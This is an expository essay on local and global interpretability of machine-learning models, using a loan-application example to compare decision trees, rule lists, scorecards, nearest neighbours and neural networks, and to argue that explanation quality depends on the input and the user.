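# Local and Global Interpretability: How Explanation Quality Depends on the Input and the User

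## Models, explanations and the words "local" and "global"

Interpretability research studies whether, and how, people can understand the outputs of machine-learning models. Such a model is a function that a computer has fitted to past examples. It takes a description of a case and returns a prediction about it. Lenders use these models to grade loan applications, hospitals to estimate a patient's risk, and US courts to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Researchers sort explanations of these predictions into "local" and "global" ones.

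A woman applies for a loan, and the lender records her income of $28,000 a year, her debt-to-income ratio of 20%, her one late payment in the past two years, and her six years in her current job. Each of these facts is a feature. Her four values together make up the input x, and the model f returns an output f(x), here "refuse". She is the decision subject, the person whom the input describes and the decision affects. The loan officer who has to tell her why is a user, someone who has to understand a model or an explanation in order to do something with it. The applicant also becomes a user if she wants to contest the refusal. Users who share a role, training or task, as loan officers do, form a user group.

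A model class is a set of models of the same form, such as all decision trees of depth at most 5. The lender first chooses a class, and training then picks one model from it, usually the one that best fits the past examples. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) treats the demand for interpretability as a restriction on the choice of class, for instance to trees of limited depth. Its set-up leaves out differences between users and between individual predictions.

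### How five kinds of model reach an output

A decision tree is a branching series of tests. Suppose the first test is whether income is under $30,000. If it is, the branch ends in a leaf marked "refuse", which the applicant reaches after one test. If not, a second test leads to "refuse" if the debt ratio exceeds 40% and "approve" otherwise. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) note in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* that each path from the top to a leaf also works as an if-then rule.

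In a rule list, the rules have a fixed order, and the first one that applies determines the decision. The lender's list might first refuse anyone with more than three late payments, then approve anyone left with an income of $60,000 or more, then refuse anyone left with an income under $30,000, and finally approve everyone else. The first two rules don't apply to the applicant, but the third does, so the lender refuses the application.

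A linear scorecard adds up points. Suppose it adds one point for every $1,000 of income and two for every year in the job, and subtracts one for every percentage point of debt ratio and ten for every late payment. An applicant with an income of $28,000, six years in the job, a 20% debt ratio and one late payment gets 28 + 12 − 20 − 10 = 10 points, and the lender approves at 25. Real credit scoring is similar. FICO, the US credit-scoring company, fits its credit models by logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum like this into a probability. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) reports that FICO gives interpretability as a reason for using it.

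A k-nearest-neighbours model keeps the records of past borrowers and, for each new application, finds the k records most like it. It then predicts the majority outcome among those records. If k is 5 and four of the five nearest borrowers defaulted, the model predicts default and the output is "refuse". This method learns no weights or rules. Its designer only chooses k and a way to measure how similar two applications are.

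A neural network passes the four numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function. The last layer gives a probability of default, say 0.62, and the lender refuses any application above 0.30. One prediction can involve millions of multiplications, and no human can follow them all from input to output, as Molnar (2025) points out in *Methods Overview*.

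A loan officer could reproduce the refusal by hand from the tree, the rule list or the scorecard. Simulatability is this ability to work out a model's output on a given input without running the model on a computer. Lipton requires that a person can step through every calculation "in *reasonable* time", and notes that for trees this requirement has two parts, following a single prediction and understanding the whole model. In a tree with ten tests on every path, a user can trace one prediction in ten steps, but would have to keep 1,024 paths in mind to know the whole tree.

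People cannot keep much in mind at once. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, puts the limit at about seven items, and Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, put it at four or five interacting variables. Lipton therefore declines to call any of these classes interpretable by nature, since a long enough rule list or a deep enough tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Researchers who want simulatable trees cap their depth, as *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) does. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, turned simulatability into an experiment called forward simulation. The experimenter shows people an explanation and an input and asks them to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct.

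### Reading a model, or explaining it afterwards

A lender who uses the scorecard can hand it to the loan officer. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. With the neural network, the lender has to add a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. People often call such a network a black box, but Rudin uses the term both for functions too complicated for anyone to comprehend and for functions that a company keeps secret. In the second sense, a four-line scorecard that the lender won't publish is also a black box to the applicant, who needs disclosure rather than an explanation method.

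The fidelity of a post hoc explanation is how closely it matches what the model does. Researchers usually measure it by counting how often the explanation gives the same output as the model. Rudin argues that fidelity can never be perfect, because an explanation that matched the model completely could replace it.

An explanation can also reproduce a model's outputs by using a feature that the model never uses. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict rearrest. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that race carried weight in it, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin answers that COMPAS may not depend on race except through age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. The general point holds even if COMPAS does use race.

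LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), fits a simple model near one input x. It restates x as readable components, such as "income under $30,000", makes many altered copies by switching random components off, and runs the black box f on every copy. It then fits a linear model with only a few nonzero weights to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. Formally, the explanation is the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g), where π_x weights copies by their closeness to x, L is the weighted squared error of g as an imitation of f, and Ω(g) penalises complexity. The loan officer gets a short list, which might show that low income counts strongly towards refusal and six years in the job count weakly against it. If the network's output curves sharply even close to the applicant, there may be no faithful linear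 model.

SHAP, introduced by Lundberg and Lee, divides the prediction among the features. It starts from the model's average output, say a default probability of 0.20, and reveals the applicant's features one at a time, crediting each with the change in the expected output. The order usually matters, so SHAP averages over all possible orders (24 for four features). The contributions then add up exactly to the prediction: 0.62 = 0.20 + 0.38 (income) + 0.09 (late payment) − 0.03 (debt ratio) − 0.02 (years in the job). Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing the output adds up like this, gives nothing to missing features, and never reduces a feature's credit when the model changes to rely on it more. Exact calculation takes a lot of computation, so in practice the software approximates the contributions.

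The line between reading a model and explaining it is less firm than this suggests. For a linear model with independent features, the SHAP contribution of a feature is its weight times the difference between its value and the average. If the average applicant earns $50,000, the applicant's income contributes 28 − 50 = −22 points on the scorecard, which anyone can work out by hand. Molnar uses the same case to argue that the two categories blur into each other.

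### Local and global explanations

A local explanation describes why a model gave its output on one input, while a global explanation describes how a model behaves on all inputs. The LIME and SHAP lists are local, and so is the tree's path to the applicant's leaf. *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Du, Liu and Hu, 2018) applies the distinction to models that people read directly as well as to post hoc methods. For post hoc methods, *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues, 2026) defines an explanation as a model of low complexity that imitates the black box with high fidelity on some region of the inputs. The explanation is global if that region includes every relevant input and local if it includes only the surroundings of one input.

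A good local explanation can be a poor global one, and Koriche and Bounia offer a way to measure the difference. They score a set of features by the chance that another applicant with the same values on those features gets the same decision. In the lender's decision tree, income alone scores 1 for the refused applicant, since the tree refuses everyone who earns $28,000, whatever their other features. A set of features that fixes the output in this way is called a sufficient reason. The global score is the average of the local score over all applicants. Suppose that 40% of applicants earn under $30,000 and that, at every income above that, the debt ratio splits applicants evenly between approval and refusal. Income alone then has a local score of 0.5 for each of the better-paid 60%, so its global score is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. Income and debt ratio together have a global score of 1.

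*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves that the average error of local explanations is never greater than the error of a global one. It also shows that the complexity a global explanation needs can grow exponentially with the number of features. When the number of features is fixed, the complexity a local explanation needs grows only logarithmically as the permitted error shrinks.

The vocabulary developed between 2016 and 2018. Lipton described local explanations as a fallback for when a neural network's full mapping can't be described succinctly, and warned that they may not hold for other inputs. Changing one pixel of an image, for example, may produce a very different map of which pixels mattered. Doshi-Velez and Kim then defined global interpretability as knowing what patterns are present in general, and local interpretability as knowing the reasons for a specific decision,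 such as rejecting a loan application. They expected global interpretability to matter for science and for detecting bias, and local interpretability to matter for justifying a decision.

They also suggested that the user's expertise might change what counts as a good explanation. A domain expert may prefer a larger model that confirms known facts, while a hospital ethicist may care more narrowly about whether decisions are ethical. These were hypotheses for later experiments. Guidotti and colleagues included both ideas as dimensions of interpretability in their survey. They found that only a few of the works they reviewed considered expertise, and none ran real experiments on how long people need to understand an explanation.

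### Two meanings of "global"

Guidotti and colleagues define global interpretability more strictly than Doshi-Velez and Kim do. They require users to understand the whole logic of the model and to be able to follow the reasoning to every possible outcome. Their definition combines scope, meaning that the explanation covers the whole model, with uniformity, meaning that users can understand every prediction. A model class is uniformly interpretable if its intended users can understand its predictions on practically every input. This definition becomes exact only once someone specifies the inputs and the users.

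Nearest neighbours has uniformity without scope. The loan officer can justify any refusal by laying out the five most similar past borrowers and what became of them. Molnar counts such a display as a full explanation of the prediction, and Lipton compares it to the way doctors cite case studies in support of a treatment. But there is nothing to hand to someone who wants to know how the model treats applicants in general, only the stored records and the measure of likeness. (The justification does assume that the user can see why the five cases are alike, which is easy with four features and probably hopeless with four hundred.)

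Suppose a lender uses a neural network to decide loan applications and trains a small decision tree to imitate it. The tree fits on a page and describes the network's overall behaviour, but it disagrees with the network on 5% of applications. If the lender receives 20,000 applications a year, 1,000 of them would come with a reason that leads to the opposite of the actual decision.

Rudin argues from a similar figure that if an explanation model is right 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong and users can't trust the rest either. This seems a little too strong for the summary tree, because the lender can run both the tree and the network on every application and flag the ones where they differ. But flagging leaves those 1,000 applicants with no explanation, so the tree's coverage, the share of inputs for which a usable explanation exists, is at most 95%. Flagging also misses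 every application on which the tree reaches the network's answer in a different way.

The errors may also be concentrated in one group. Most of the 5% could be people who have just changed jobs, and the tree might be wrong about them nearly every time. Ribeiro and colleagues write that global fidelity would imply local fidelity, which is true if the tree matches the network everywhere. But a tree that matches it for 95% of applicants on average could still be wrong about everyone in a group that makes up less than 5% of them.

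A four-line scorecard plausibly has both scope and uniformity, at least for a loan officer, but few models are that small. Molnar would reserve the phrase "entirely interpretable" for very sparse linear models and very short trees, if he used it at all, and in an earlier chapter, *Scope of Interpretability*, he doubts that anyone can picture even a linear model with five features. If that is right, most of what people call global understanding is knowledge of parts and averages, such as a ranking of features by importance. A ranking with income at the top can be accurate and still not help an applicant whom the lender turned down over late payments.

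## Interpretability as a property of a whole model class

A lender has to choose a type of model before it knows who will apply. So people tend to ask whether small decision trees or short scorecards are interpretable in general, without reference to a particular applicant or loan officer. Dziugaite and colleagues formalized this general notion of interpretability and acknowledged what it leaves out.

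### The interpretable subset

Their framework starts with the set H of all models a learning algorithm could return. Someone judges whether each model is interpretable, and those judged interpretable form a subset, H_I. Without an interpretability requirement, the algorithm returns the model in H that makes the fewest errors on the training examples (empirical risk minimisation). If interpretability is required, it does the same but searches only H_I. The best model in H_I can't be more accurate than the best model in H, because H includes every model in H_I. But when training data is limited, searching only H_I may still produce a more accurate model.

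The judge can choose almost any criterion for interpretability, and a depth limit for trees is only one option. If H is a set of neural networks, H_I might contain the ones with no hidden layer, which are linear models. Dziugaite and colleagues also imagine counting an image classifier as interpretable if the image regions that most influence its output would make sense to a group of annotators. That condition would be hard to write as a formula, but it still defines a definite subset. The only firm rule is that the judgement can't depend on the training sample, though it can depend on the task, the audience, or data that the algorithm doesn't train on.

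Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, adopts this model and extends it to demands that restrict the choice only indirectly. For example, a hospital might require reliable confidence intervals for every prediction. The theory behind such intervals is firmer for linear and logistic models than for deep networks, so the hospital may end up with a linear model without having asked for one. Explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP work on any model, so they usually leave H unchanged.

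The members of H are representations of classifiers, not functions. A function pairs each input with an output, and a representation is a particular way of writing that function down, such as a tree or a table of weights. Two networks with different weights can represent the same function, but Dziugaite and colleagues count them separately because a person may be able to read one representation of a classifier and not another.

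Suppose a lender approves anyone who meets all four conditions on list A, all four on list B, or all four on list C. That rule fits on three lines. The lender could also write it as 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requirements, all of which an applicant must meet. Each would have the form "one condition from A, or one from B, or one from C". Both versions give every applicant the same decision, but only the first is easy to read. Dziugaite and colleagues use the general form of this example to show that requiring a readable rule can increase computing time. Finding an accurate rule of the three-line kind is intractable in general (under a standard assumption in complexity theory), while finding one of the long kind is feasible.

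The same thing happens with trees. The lender's tree from earlier refuses anyone with an income under $30,000 or a debt ratio over 40%, and it could run those two tests in either order. If income comes first, the applicant who earns $28,000 is refused after one test. If the debt ratio comes first, she needs two, because her ratio of 20% passes. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025) measures how common such duplicates are. For a dataset of 6,907 people released from prison, it reports about 12,785 close-to-optimal trees but only about 2,135 different functions among them. That is roughly six trees per function, and a user may find some of them easier to follow than others.

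### Putting the input and the user back

Dziugaite and colleagues explicitly exclude the possibilities that different people judge the same model differently and that people judge interpretability one prediction at a time. H_I can still depend on the audience, since one analysis can define it for radiologists and another for patients, but each analysis applies a single definition to everyone.

*A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) later relaxed part of this by replacing the yes-or-no judgment of interpretability with a number, such as the depth of a tree, so that each lender can set its own limit. The number still describes the whole model and is the same for everyone.

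*Explainable Empirical Risk Minimization* (Zhang, Karakasidis and colleagues, 2020) measures how explainable a model is to a particular user. Each training example comes with a signal from that user, such as whether a tweet contains a keyword the user associates with hate speech. Explainability is a constant minus the conditional entropy of the model's predictions given the signal, so it is high when someone who knows the signal has little doubt about what the model will predict. The measure is specific to one user, but it averages over all inputs. A model also scores higher when it agrees with the user's expectations, which isn't quite the same as being understandable. For example, a loan officer could follow a scorecard perfectly and still find some of its decisions surprising.

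In *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) count, for each unfavourable decision, how many of the person's features would have to change to typical values to flip the decision. If a lender refuses an applicant only because she has no credit history, the count is 1, however many features the model uses. The count therefore depends on the input but not on who is reading the explanation.

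Interpretability can again depend on both the input and the user if its basic quantity is a probability instead of a yes-or-no verdict. We can write I(h, x, u) for the probability that user u does the required task correctly with model h on input x. This notation is not standard, and Dziugaite and colleagues have nothing like it. The quantity has to be a probability because the same loan officer might add up the same scorecard correctly on Monday and wrongly on Friday.

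The value of I depends heavily on the task, as an experiment by Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, shows. They asked 1,000 people to work out by hand the output of a decision tree, a logistic regression and a tiny neural network. They then changed the input slightly and asked for the new output, without giving people space to redo the calculation. Half of the correct answers were "yes", so guessing would score about 50%. These are the results for the 930 participants who passed an attention check and said they had fully tried:

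| Task | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work out the output | 77% | 64% | 60% |
| Say what happens after a small change | 77% | 62% | 54% |

The network did better than chance on the first task, but its 54% on the second was statistically indistinguishable from guessing. All six figures are averages of I over people and inputs, so they don't show whether the mistakes came from particular people or particular inputs.

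To define a uniformly interpretable class, choose a standard τ, such as a 0.9 chance of doing the task correctly, a group of users U, and a small share ε of inputs to disregard. A class is uniformly interpretable if

for every model h in the class and every user u in U, I(h, x, u) ≥ τ on at least a share 1 − ε of inputs x.

A model class can fail to be interpretable in different ways. It is input-dependent if the same user reaches the standard on more than a share ε of inputs and misses it on more than a share ε. It is user-dependent if, on more than a share ε of inputs, some users reach the standard and others miss it. A class can be both, or it can be neither and still fail. For example, large neural networks fail when the task is to work out the output by hand, because nobody can do it on any input. A class may also fail only because the definition covers every model in it, as with the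 class of all decision trees, which includes some enormous ones.

(Bressan and colleagues also use the phrase "uniformly interpretable", but for something else. In their sense, for any desired accuracy, a single limit on tree depth has to work for every possible distribution of inputs. Users don't come into it.)

### Mean, worst case and coverage

A single interpretability score for each model would be useful. For a fixed user, computing one requires summarising explanation quality over inputs, and different summaries can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

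Suppose a lender is choosing between a tree and a scorecard that are equally accurate. The tree needs 2 tests for 60% of applicants, 5 tests for 30% and 12 tests for the remaining 10%. The scorecard needs 8 steps for everyone: four multiplications, three additions and a comparison with the pass mark. The tree averages 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 12 = 3.9 steps, less than half the scorecard's 8. But its worst case is 12 steps, which is more than the scorecard ever needs.

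Suppose each loan officer can reliably follow a certain number of steps and no more. The chance given by I is then 1 up to the officer's limit and 0 beyond it. Coverage at that limit is the share of applicants whose decision the officer can follow.

| Steps the officer can follow | Applicants covered by the tree | Applicants covered by the scorecard |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 60% | 0% |
| 5 to 7 | 90% | 0% |
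| 8 to 11 | 90% | 100% |
| 12 or more | 100% | 100% |

An officer who can follow five steps should prefer the tree, because they can follow it for 90% of applicants and can't follow the scorecard for any. An officer who can follow eight steps should prefer the scorecard, which they can follow for every applicant. Which model is more interpretable therefore depends on the user and on the summary used to compare them.

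If the lender employs both kinds of officer, the tree is input-dependent and the scorecard is user-dependent. An applicant whose officer can follow only five steps of the scorecard can ask for a colleague, or the lender can train its staff. Neither kind of officer can follow the tree's decision for the last 10% of applicants, so switching officers doesn't help and the lender would have to change the model. The scorecard has higher average coverage than the tree only if more than 90% of the officers can follow eight steps (assuming that all of them can follow at least five).

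Real models show both patterns. Slack and colleagues counted the operations a computer performs per prediction. One of their example trees took 17 for one input and 32 for another, while a given logistic regression took the same number for every input. Their results also suggest caution about comparing steps across types of model, because participants' accuracy clearly fell as the number of operations rose for trees but showed no clear trend for logistic regression or neural networks. Comparing a value with $30,000 is probably easier than multiplying, in which case eight scorecard steps are harder than eight tree tests and the table understates how hard the scorecard is to follow.

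Researchers have found uses for all three summaries. In *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) use the mean. They train neural networks with a penalty on the average number of tests per input in a decision tree that imitates the network. The mean is the right measure of total workload, since 1,000 applications would take 3,900 steps with the tree and 8,000 with the scorecard. *XAudit* (2022) supports averages in a related problem, where an auditor queries a decision tree. The worst-case number of queries grows with the number of nodes, but the average over 1,000 runs was consistently far lower. A low average is good enough for an auditor, but it doesn't help an applicant in the last 10%, because it comes from other people's easier cases.

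Wu and colleagues also penalise complexity separately within regions that make sense to experts, such as surgical and non-surgical patients in intensive care. This prevents a model from being simple for one kind of patient but complex for another, though only across the regions that someone has defined.

A cap on depth controls the worst case. *Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction* (2026) also does this by limiting the number of decision steps that any input can trigger. Limiting the worst case protects every applicant, but a single rare branch can determine what the worst case is. If one applicant in 10,000 needed 40 tests, a tree that took 2 tests for everyone else would look worse than the scorecard by this measure.

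Coverage avoids both problems but requires deciding what counts as a usable explanation. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (Schwartz, Berton and van Erven, 2026) trains trees that pass some inputs to a black box, and measures the share passed on. On a standard set of bird photographs, one such tree gave sufficient explanations for 57% of inputs. The tree was up to eight tests deep, so the figure could be lower for a user who can follow only five.

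Restricting what explanations can mention can also reduce coverage. Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict reoffending and then barred explanations from mentioning age or gender. About 34% of the people the model marked as likely to reoffend were left without an explanation, because no change to their other features would have flipped the prediction. Retraining the model with explanations in mind reduced that share to about 3%, but accuracy fell from 68% to 65%.

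### Three hard cases

A perfectly balanced tree with 4,096 leaves is 12 tests deep, so it meets the definition for officers who can follow 12 tests. This seems right, because an officer can follow those tests without keeping the whole tree in mind.

Trees with a loose depth limit are harder for users to understand. In *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* (2023), trees with a maximum depth of 20 produced explanations with well over the five to nine items that the paper takes as the limit of human understanding. But the length of a path can overstate the difficulty. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022) proves that a path can be arbitrarily longer than the reason a prediction needs. For example, when the lender's two-test tree tests the debt ratio first, the refused applicant's path includes her debt ratio, even though her income alone is a sufficient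 reason for the refusal. An officer with a limit of five items may therefore cope with a path of 12 if the task is to state a sufficient reason and software has already identified it.

Zhang and colleagues point out that people may struggle to grasp a linear model with a huge number of features. Working out the output of a 500-term model by hand would take 500 multiplications for every applicant, so practically no one could do it for any input. But a refused applicant may have a different task, such as finding out what counted against her. Sun, Wang and Rudin (2024) argue in *Improving Decision Sparsity* that people don't care about variables that had no part in the decision about them, so the size of the whole model is the wrong thing to measure.

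Some evidence suggests that the reasons for a single decision can be short even when the model uses many features. Sun, Chen and colleagues tested models that used up to 20 features on German credit data. On average, changing fewer than two of an applicant's features to typical values was enough to flip a bad credit rating. On a FICO credit dataset, the average was about four. They also trained linear models in which every feature had a nonzero weight, yet changing a single feature of a typical person was always enough to produce the prediction in question.

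Twenty features are far fewer than 500, so this doesn't settle the case. The applicant can also understand the statement "with a typical credit history you would have been approved" without being able to check it, since that requires running the model, and she learns little from it about the other 499 terms. The 500-term model may be interpretable enough for her but useless to a loan officer who has to verify the calculation.

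The most awkward case is a short formula over meaningless features. Suppose a neural network compresses each application into two numbers, z₁ and z₂, and the lender approves whenever 3z₁ − z₂ is greater than 5. Anyone with a calculator can get the right output for every applicant. This model is therefore uniformly interpretable for the task of working out the output, even though its users have no idea why it refuses people.

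Slack and colleagues gave their participants something close to this, using synthetic data with features called a, b, c and so on to keep domain knowledge out of the experiment. The 77% of people who got the tree right showed that they could follow instructions, which is necessary for understanding a model but surely isn't enough.

One solution is to add a condition on the features. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues, 2025) requires every feature to have a meaning that is clear to the user without further explanation. Another solution, which correctly rules out the short formula, is to choose a task that people can't do without knowing what the features mean, such as spotting a wrong entry in an application or telling the applicant what she could change.

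The second solution seems better, because whether a feature has a clear meaning also depends on the user. Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues illustrate their framework with medical data that include the diffusion capacity of the lungs. A lung specialist knows what that is and would notice an implausible value, but most patients wouldn't. A rule that uses this feature is therefore user-dependent for the task of spotting errors, even if the rule is only one line long.

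### Whether a plain yes or no would do

All of this may seem more elaborate than necessary. Researchers don't agree on what interpretability is, and Dziugaite and colleagues got results because they didn't wait for a definition. Some of their conclusions require only that H_I be a subset of H. Fazelpour defends the same approach, arguing that people who disagree about what makes a model interpretable can still study the effects of requiring interpretability.

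Another practical objection is that nobody can measure I for every applicant and every loan officer. Slack and colleagues paid 1,000 people $3.50 each and still tested each trained model on at most eight starting inputs. In any case, the lender needs a yes or no answer to decide whether to use the tree.

These points are mostly right, but they support a yes-or-no judgment only as the last step. The lender can first name the task, the officers and the summary, and then define H_I as, say, every model that covers at least 95% of applicants for every officer. The results of Dziugaite and colleagues still hold, because they apply to any subset that doesn't depend on the training sample. However, the lender has to estimate coverage on applications that it keeps out of training. Otherwise H_I would depend on the training sample, which Dziugaite and colleagues list as an open problem.

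The lender could estimate I from samples, by counting the steps for a few thousand past applications and testing some of its officers to see how many steps they can follow. The estimate would be rough, since people don't go from always succeeding to always failing at a fixed number of steps, but it would be enough to distinguish the tree from the scorecard in the example.

Fazelpour also gives a reason not to start with a yes or no, though not in those terms. People usually want interpretability for other goals, such as safety, better decisions or fair procedures, and these goals plausibly call for different users and summaries. If the lender mainly wants its officers to work faster, the mean may be enough. If it owes each applicant a reason, it needs coverage or the worst case. A model could therefore belong in H_I for the first purpose but not the second.

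When I hardly varies between applicants or officers, the lender loses nothing by skipping these steps. Such small variation is plausible for a four-line scorecard with everyday features and trained staff. If a lender using the example tree required 90% coverage, it would record a yes for both kinds of officer, and the record would not show that the same 10% of applicants are left without an explanation each time.

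## How the effort of understanding varies by input in trees, rule lists and other transparent models

A lender that records only that a model is interpretable overall won't know which applicants it will struggle to give reasons to. In models usually called interpretable, which decisions are hard to explain depends largely on the model's structure. Trees and rule lists handle some inputs in a step or two and others in a dozen. Linear models and nearest neighbours take the same number of steps for every input, but some of their decisions are still harder to explain than others.

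### Where the hard inputs come from

Each test in an ordinary decision tree looks at one feature, so a tree can't directly compare two features. Suppose a lender approves exactly those applicants whose savings exceed the loan they want, and both amounts range from zero to $64,000. A tree can only do this by repeated halving. It tests whether the savings are under $32,000 and then whether the loan is. If only one of them is, that settles which is larger. If both are in the same half, the tree tests both again at the midpoint of that half, and so on.

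An applicant with savings of $10,000 gets an answer after two tests if they want $50,000, but after 12 if they want $11,000. If applicants are spread evenly across savings and requested amounts, half of them need only two tests and the average is about four, but one in 1,024 still has no answer after 20.

*Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) uses the same boundary, y = x, to argue that a tree can split a simple concept into many rules that are no more informative than a neural network's weights. This criticism seems fair for the tree as a whole and for applicants close to the line. It is too harsh for the applicant who wants $50,000, because "your savings are under $32,000 and the loan is over $32,000" is a good reason.

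In a rule list, the effort depends on the position of the rule that fires, since a rule applies only if every earlier rule has failed. *Optimal Decision Lists using SAT* (2020) therefore measures an explanation by the total size of the rule that fires and all the rules above it. If no rule fires, the explanation is the whole list. In the lender's list from earlier, someone with five late payments meets the first rule, so the explanation has one condition. The explanation for the applicant who earns $28,000 has three, because the rules on late payments and on incomes of $60,000 or more come before the one that refuses her.

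This count can be too high. Her income of $28,000 is a sufficient reason for the refusal on its own. It fails the $60,000 rule, and her late payments make no difference because the late-payment rule also leads to refusal.

Another way to avoid the problem is to use unordered rules. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2020), in *Computing Optimal Decision Sets with SAT*, train sets of such rules, in which a single rule explains each prediction. But without an order, two rules with opposite outcomes can apply to the same person, or no rule may apply at all, and these cases are then the hard ones to understand.

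A linear model does the same number of multiplications and additions for every input, so its predictions tend to be equally easy or hard to follow. In *How Simple Can It Get?*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) trained a model of loan default that is a product of powers of 42 features, which becomes a weighted sum after taking logarithms. The whole formula is visible, but it is too cumbersome to use as an explanation for any applicant. They cut it down to seven features and kept only the direction of each effect, such as "total payment is low".

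The size of a reason can vary between inputs even when the number of steps is constant. Suppose a lender checks each application for ten warning signs of fraud, gives one point per sign, and flags anyone with at least one point. Adding up the points takes the same work every time. But one sign is a sufficient reason for flagging an applicant, while the only sufficient reason for not flagging one is the absence of all ten.

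In *Interpretable DNFs*, Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel (2025) call a family of models interpretable only if there is a fixed number k such that every decision by every model in the family has a sufficient reason with at most k features. Among commonly used families, only trees with a small depth limit meet this definition. Linear models and rule lists can fail because the number of features in their sufficient reasons may grow with the total number of features.

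A nearest-neighbour model always gives the user the same number of cases to read. With five neighbours and four features, a loan officer looks at 20 values for every applicant. Practically every explanation is therefore readable if a single past case is, and otherwise none is.

The explanations can still differ in how convincing they are. Five defaults out of five support refusal more strongly than three out of five, and if an applicant is unlike anyone in the records, even the five most similar cases won't be very similar.

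### The experiment by Slack and colleagues

Slack and colleagues' comparison of 17 and 32 operations comes from a single tree with two features, a and b. The input a = −80, b = 200 reaches a leaf after five tests, and a = −64, b = 115 does so after ten. Each test takes three operations (fetching a value, checking whether the path has ended, and choosing a branch), and the leaf adds two more.

A path with ten tests on two features tests the same two numbers repeatedly, as in the savings example. The cause may also be similar, because Slack and colleagues rotated three of their four synthetic datasets around an axis, which would tilt any straight boundary and force a tree to approximate it in steps.

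Each participant saw a tree, a logistic regression and a neural network in random order, each trained on a different dataset. The tree was a flow chart. For the logistic regression, participants filled in a worksheet by multiplying, adding and evaluating a formula that they could type into a search engine. For the network, they filled in a similar worksheet for every node, with one page per layer. When the input changed slightly, participants could see their earlier working for the logistic regression and the network, but had no blanks to fill in again.

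Slack and colleagues count a model as locally interpretable only if people can do both tasks, working out the output and then saying what happens after the change. These are the results for the 930 participants, out of 1,000, whose answers they analysed:

| | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tasks correct | 594 (64%) | 425 (46%) | 337 (36%) |
| Second task correct, among those who got the first right | 83% | 72% | 61% |

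Someone who guessed both answers would get both right about 25% of the time. Someone who worked out the first output and then always answered "no change" would be right on the second task about half the time, so the network's 61% is weak evidence of understanding. The tree may have done better because a small change to an input can change its output only by crossing a threshold on the path, and the user can check those thresholds one by one. In a network, the same change alters several intermediate sums.

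People took longer as the number of operations rose, on each task and on the two combined. Accuracy clearly fell with size only for trees, but larger models of the other types may also be harder to use accurately. The logistic regressions and networks covered narrower ranges of size, and their ranges didn't overlap, so the effect of size is hard to separate from the effect of model type. Some participants may also have misunderstood the arithmetic altogether. Some took more than 30 minutes over a network, and people consistently failed on the largest networks. Slack and colleagues suggest a limit of roughly 100 operations, but they had no trees or logistic regressions of that size to compare.

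The experiment has other limits. It used synthetic data, displayed each type of model in only one way, and tested a network with a single hidden layer of only three units. A survey error also removed two of the eight inputs for one of the trees. Because different people saw different inputs, the results can show that longer paths produce more mistakes on average, but not that the same person copes with one input and fails on another.

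### When a path is longer than the reason it contains

Operation counts assume that the user has to follow the whole path. Often part of it is unnecessary. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* gives a small example from a textbook, a tree that predicts whether someone will read an email:

- If the email is long, the person skips it.
- If it is short and starts a new thread, the person reads it.
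- If it is short and continues an old thread, the person reads it when they know the author and skips it when they don't.

A short email from a known author in an old thread goes through three tests, but the thread test is redundant because the person would also read a short email that started a new thread. Being short and from a known author is a sufficient reason to read it. For a short email from an unknown author in an old thread, the length test is redundant because the person would skip a long email anyway. So two of the tree's four paths are longer than they need to be.

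Redundant tests are common in practice. In the same work, trees trained on a wide range of public datasets had redundant tests on an average of 32% of paths with one tool and 47% with another. The share varied widely between datasets. With the first tool, 86% of paths had a redundant test on a dataset about cars, and none did on one about handwritten digits. Trees from methods that look for the smallest accurate tree also had redundant tests. In one such tree for tic-tac-toe, a path tests five squares, although an X in the two right-hand corners is enough to determine the prediction. In a much deeper tree for thyroid disease, a path of length 40 contained sets of only five or six features that were each enough to determine the prediction.

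Sometimes no tree can avoid the redundancy, as in the example of the ten warning signs. The tree can flag an application as soon as it finds one sign, but if the first sign it tests is absent, it still has to check the other nine in the same way. An applicant who has only the last sign therefore goes through all ten tests, although that sign alone is a sufficient reason for flagging the application. The same argument applies to any number of signs and any order of tests.

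An applicant with no warning signs follows the same ten tests up to the final answer, but none of them is redundant. Software can therefore shorten the explanation for the flagged applicant but not for this one. Removing redundant tests took well under a second per tree on average, though finding the shortest possible reason is a harder problem. A user who sees only the tree can't easily tell whether their explanation could be shortened.

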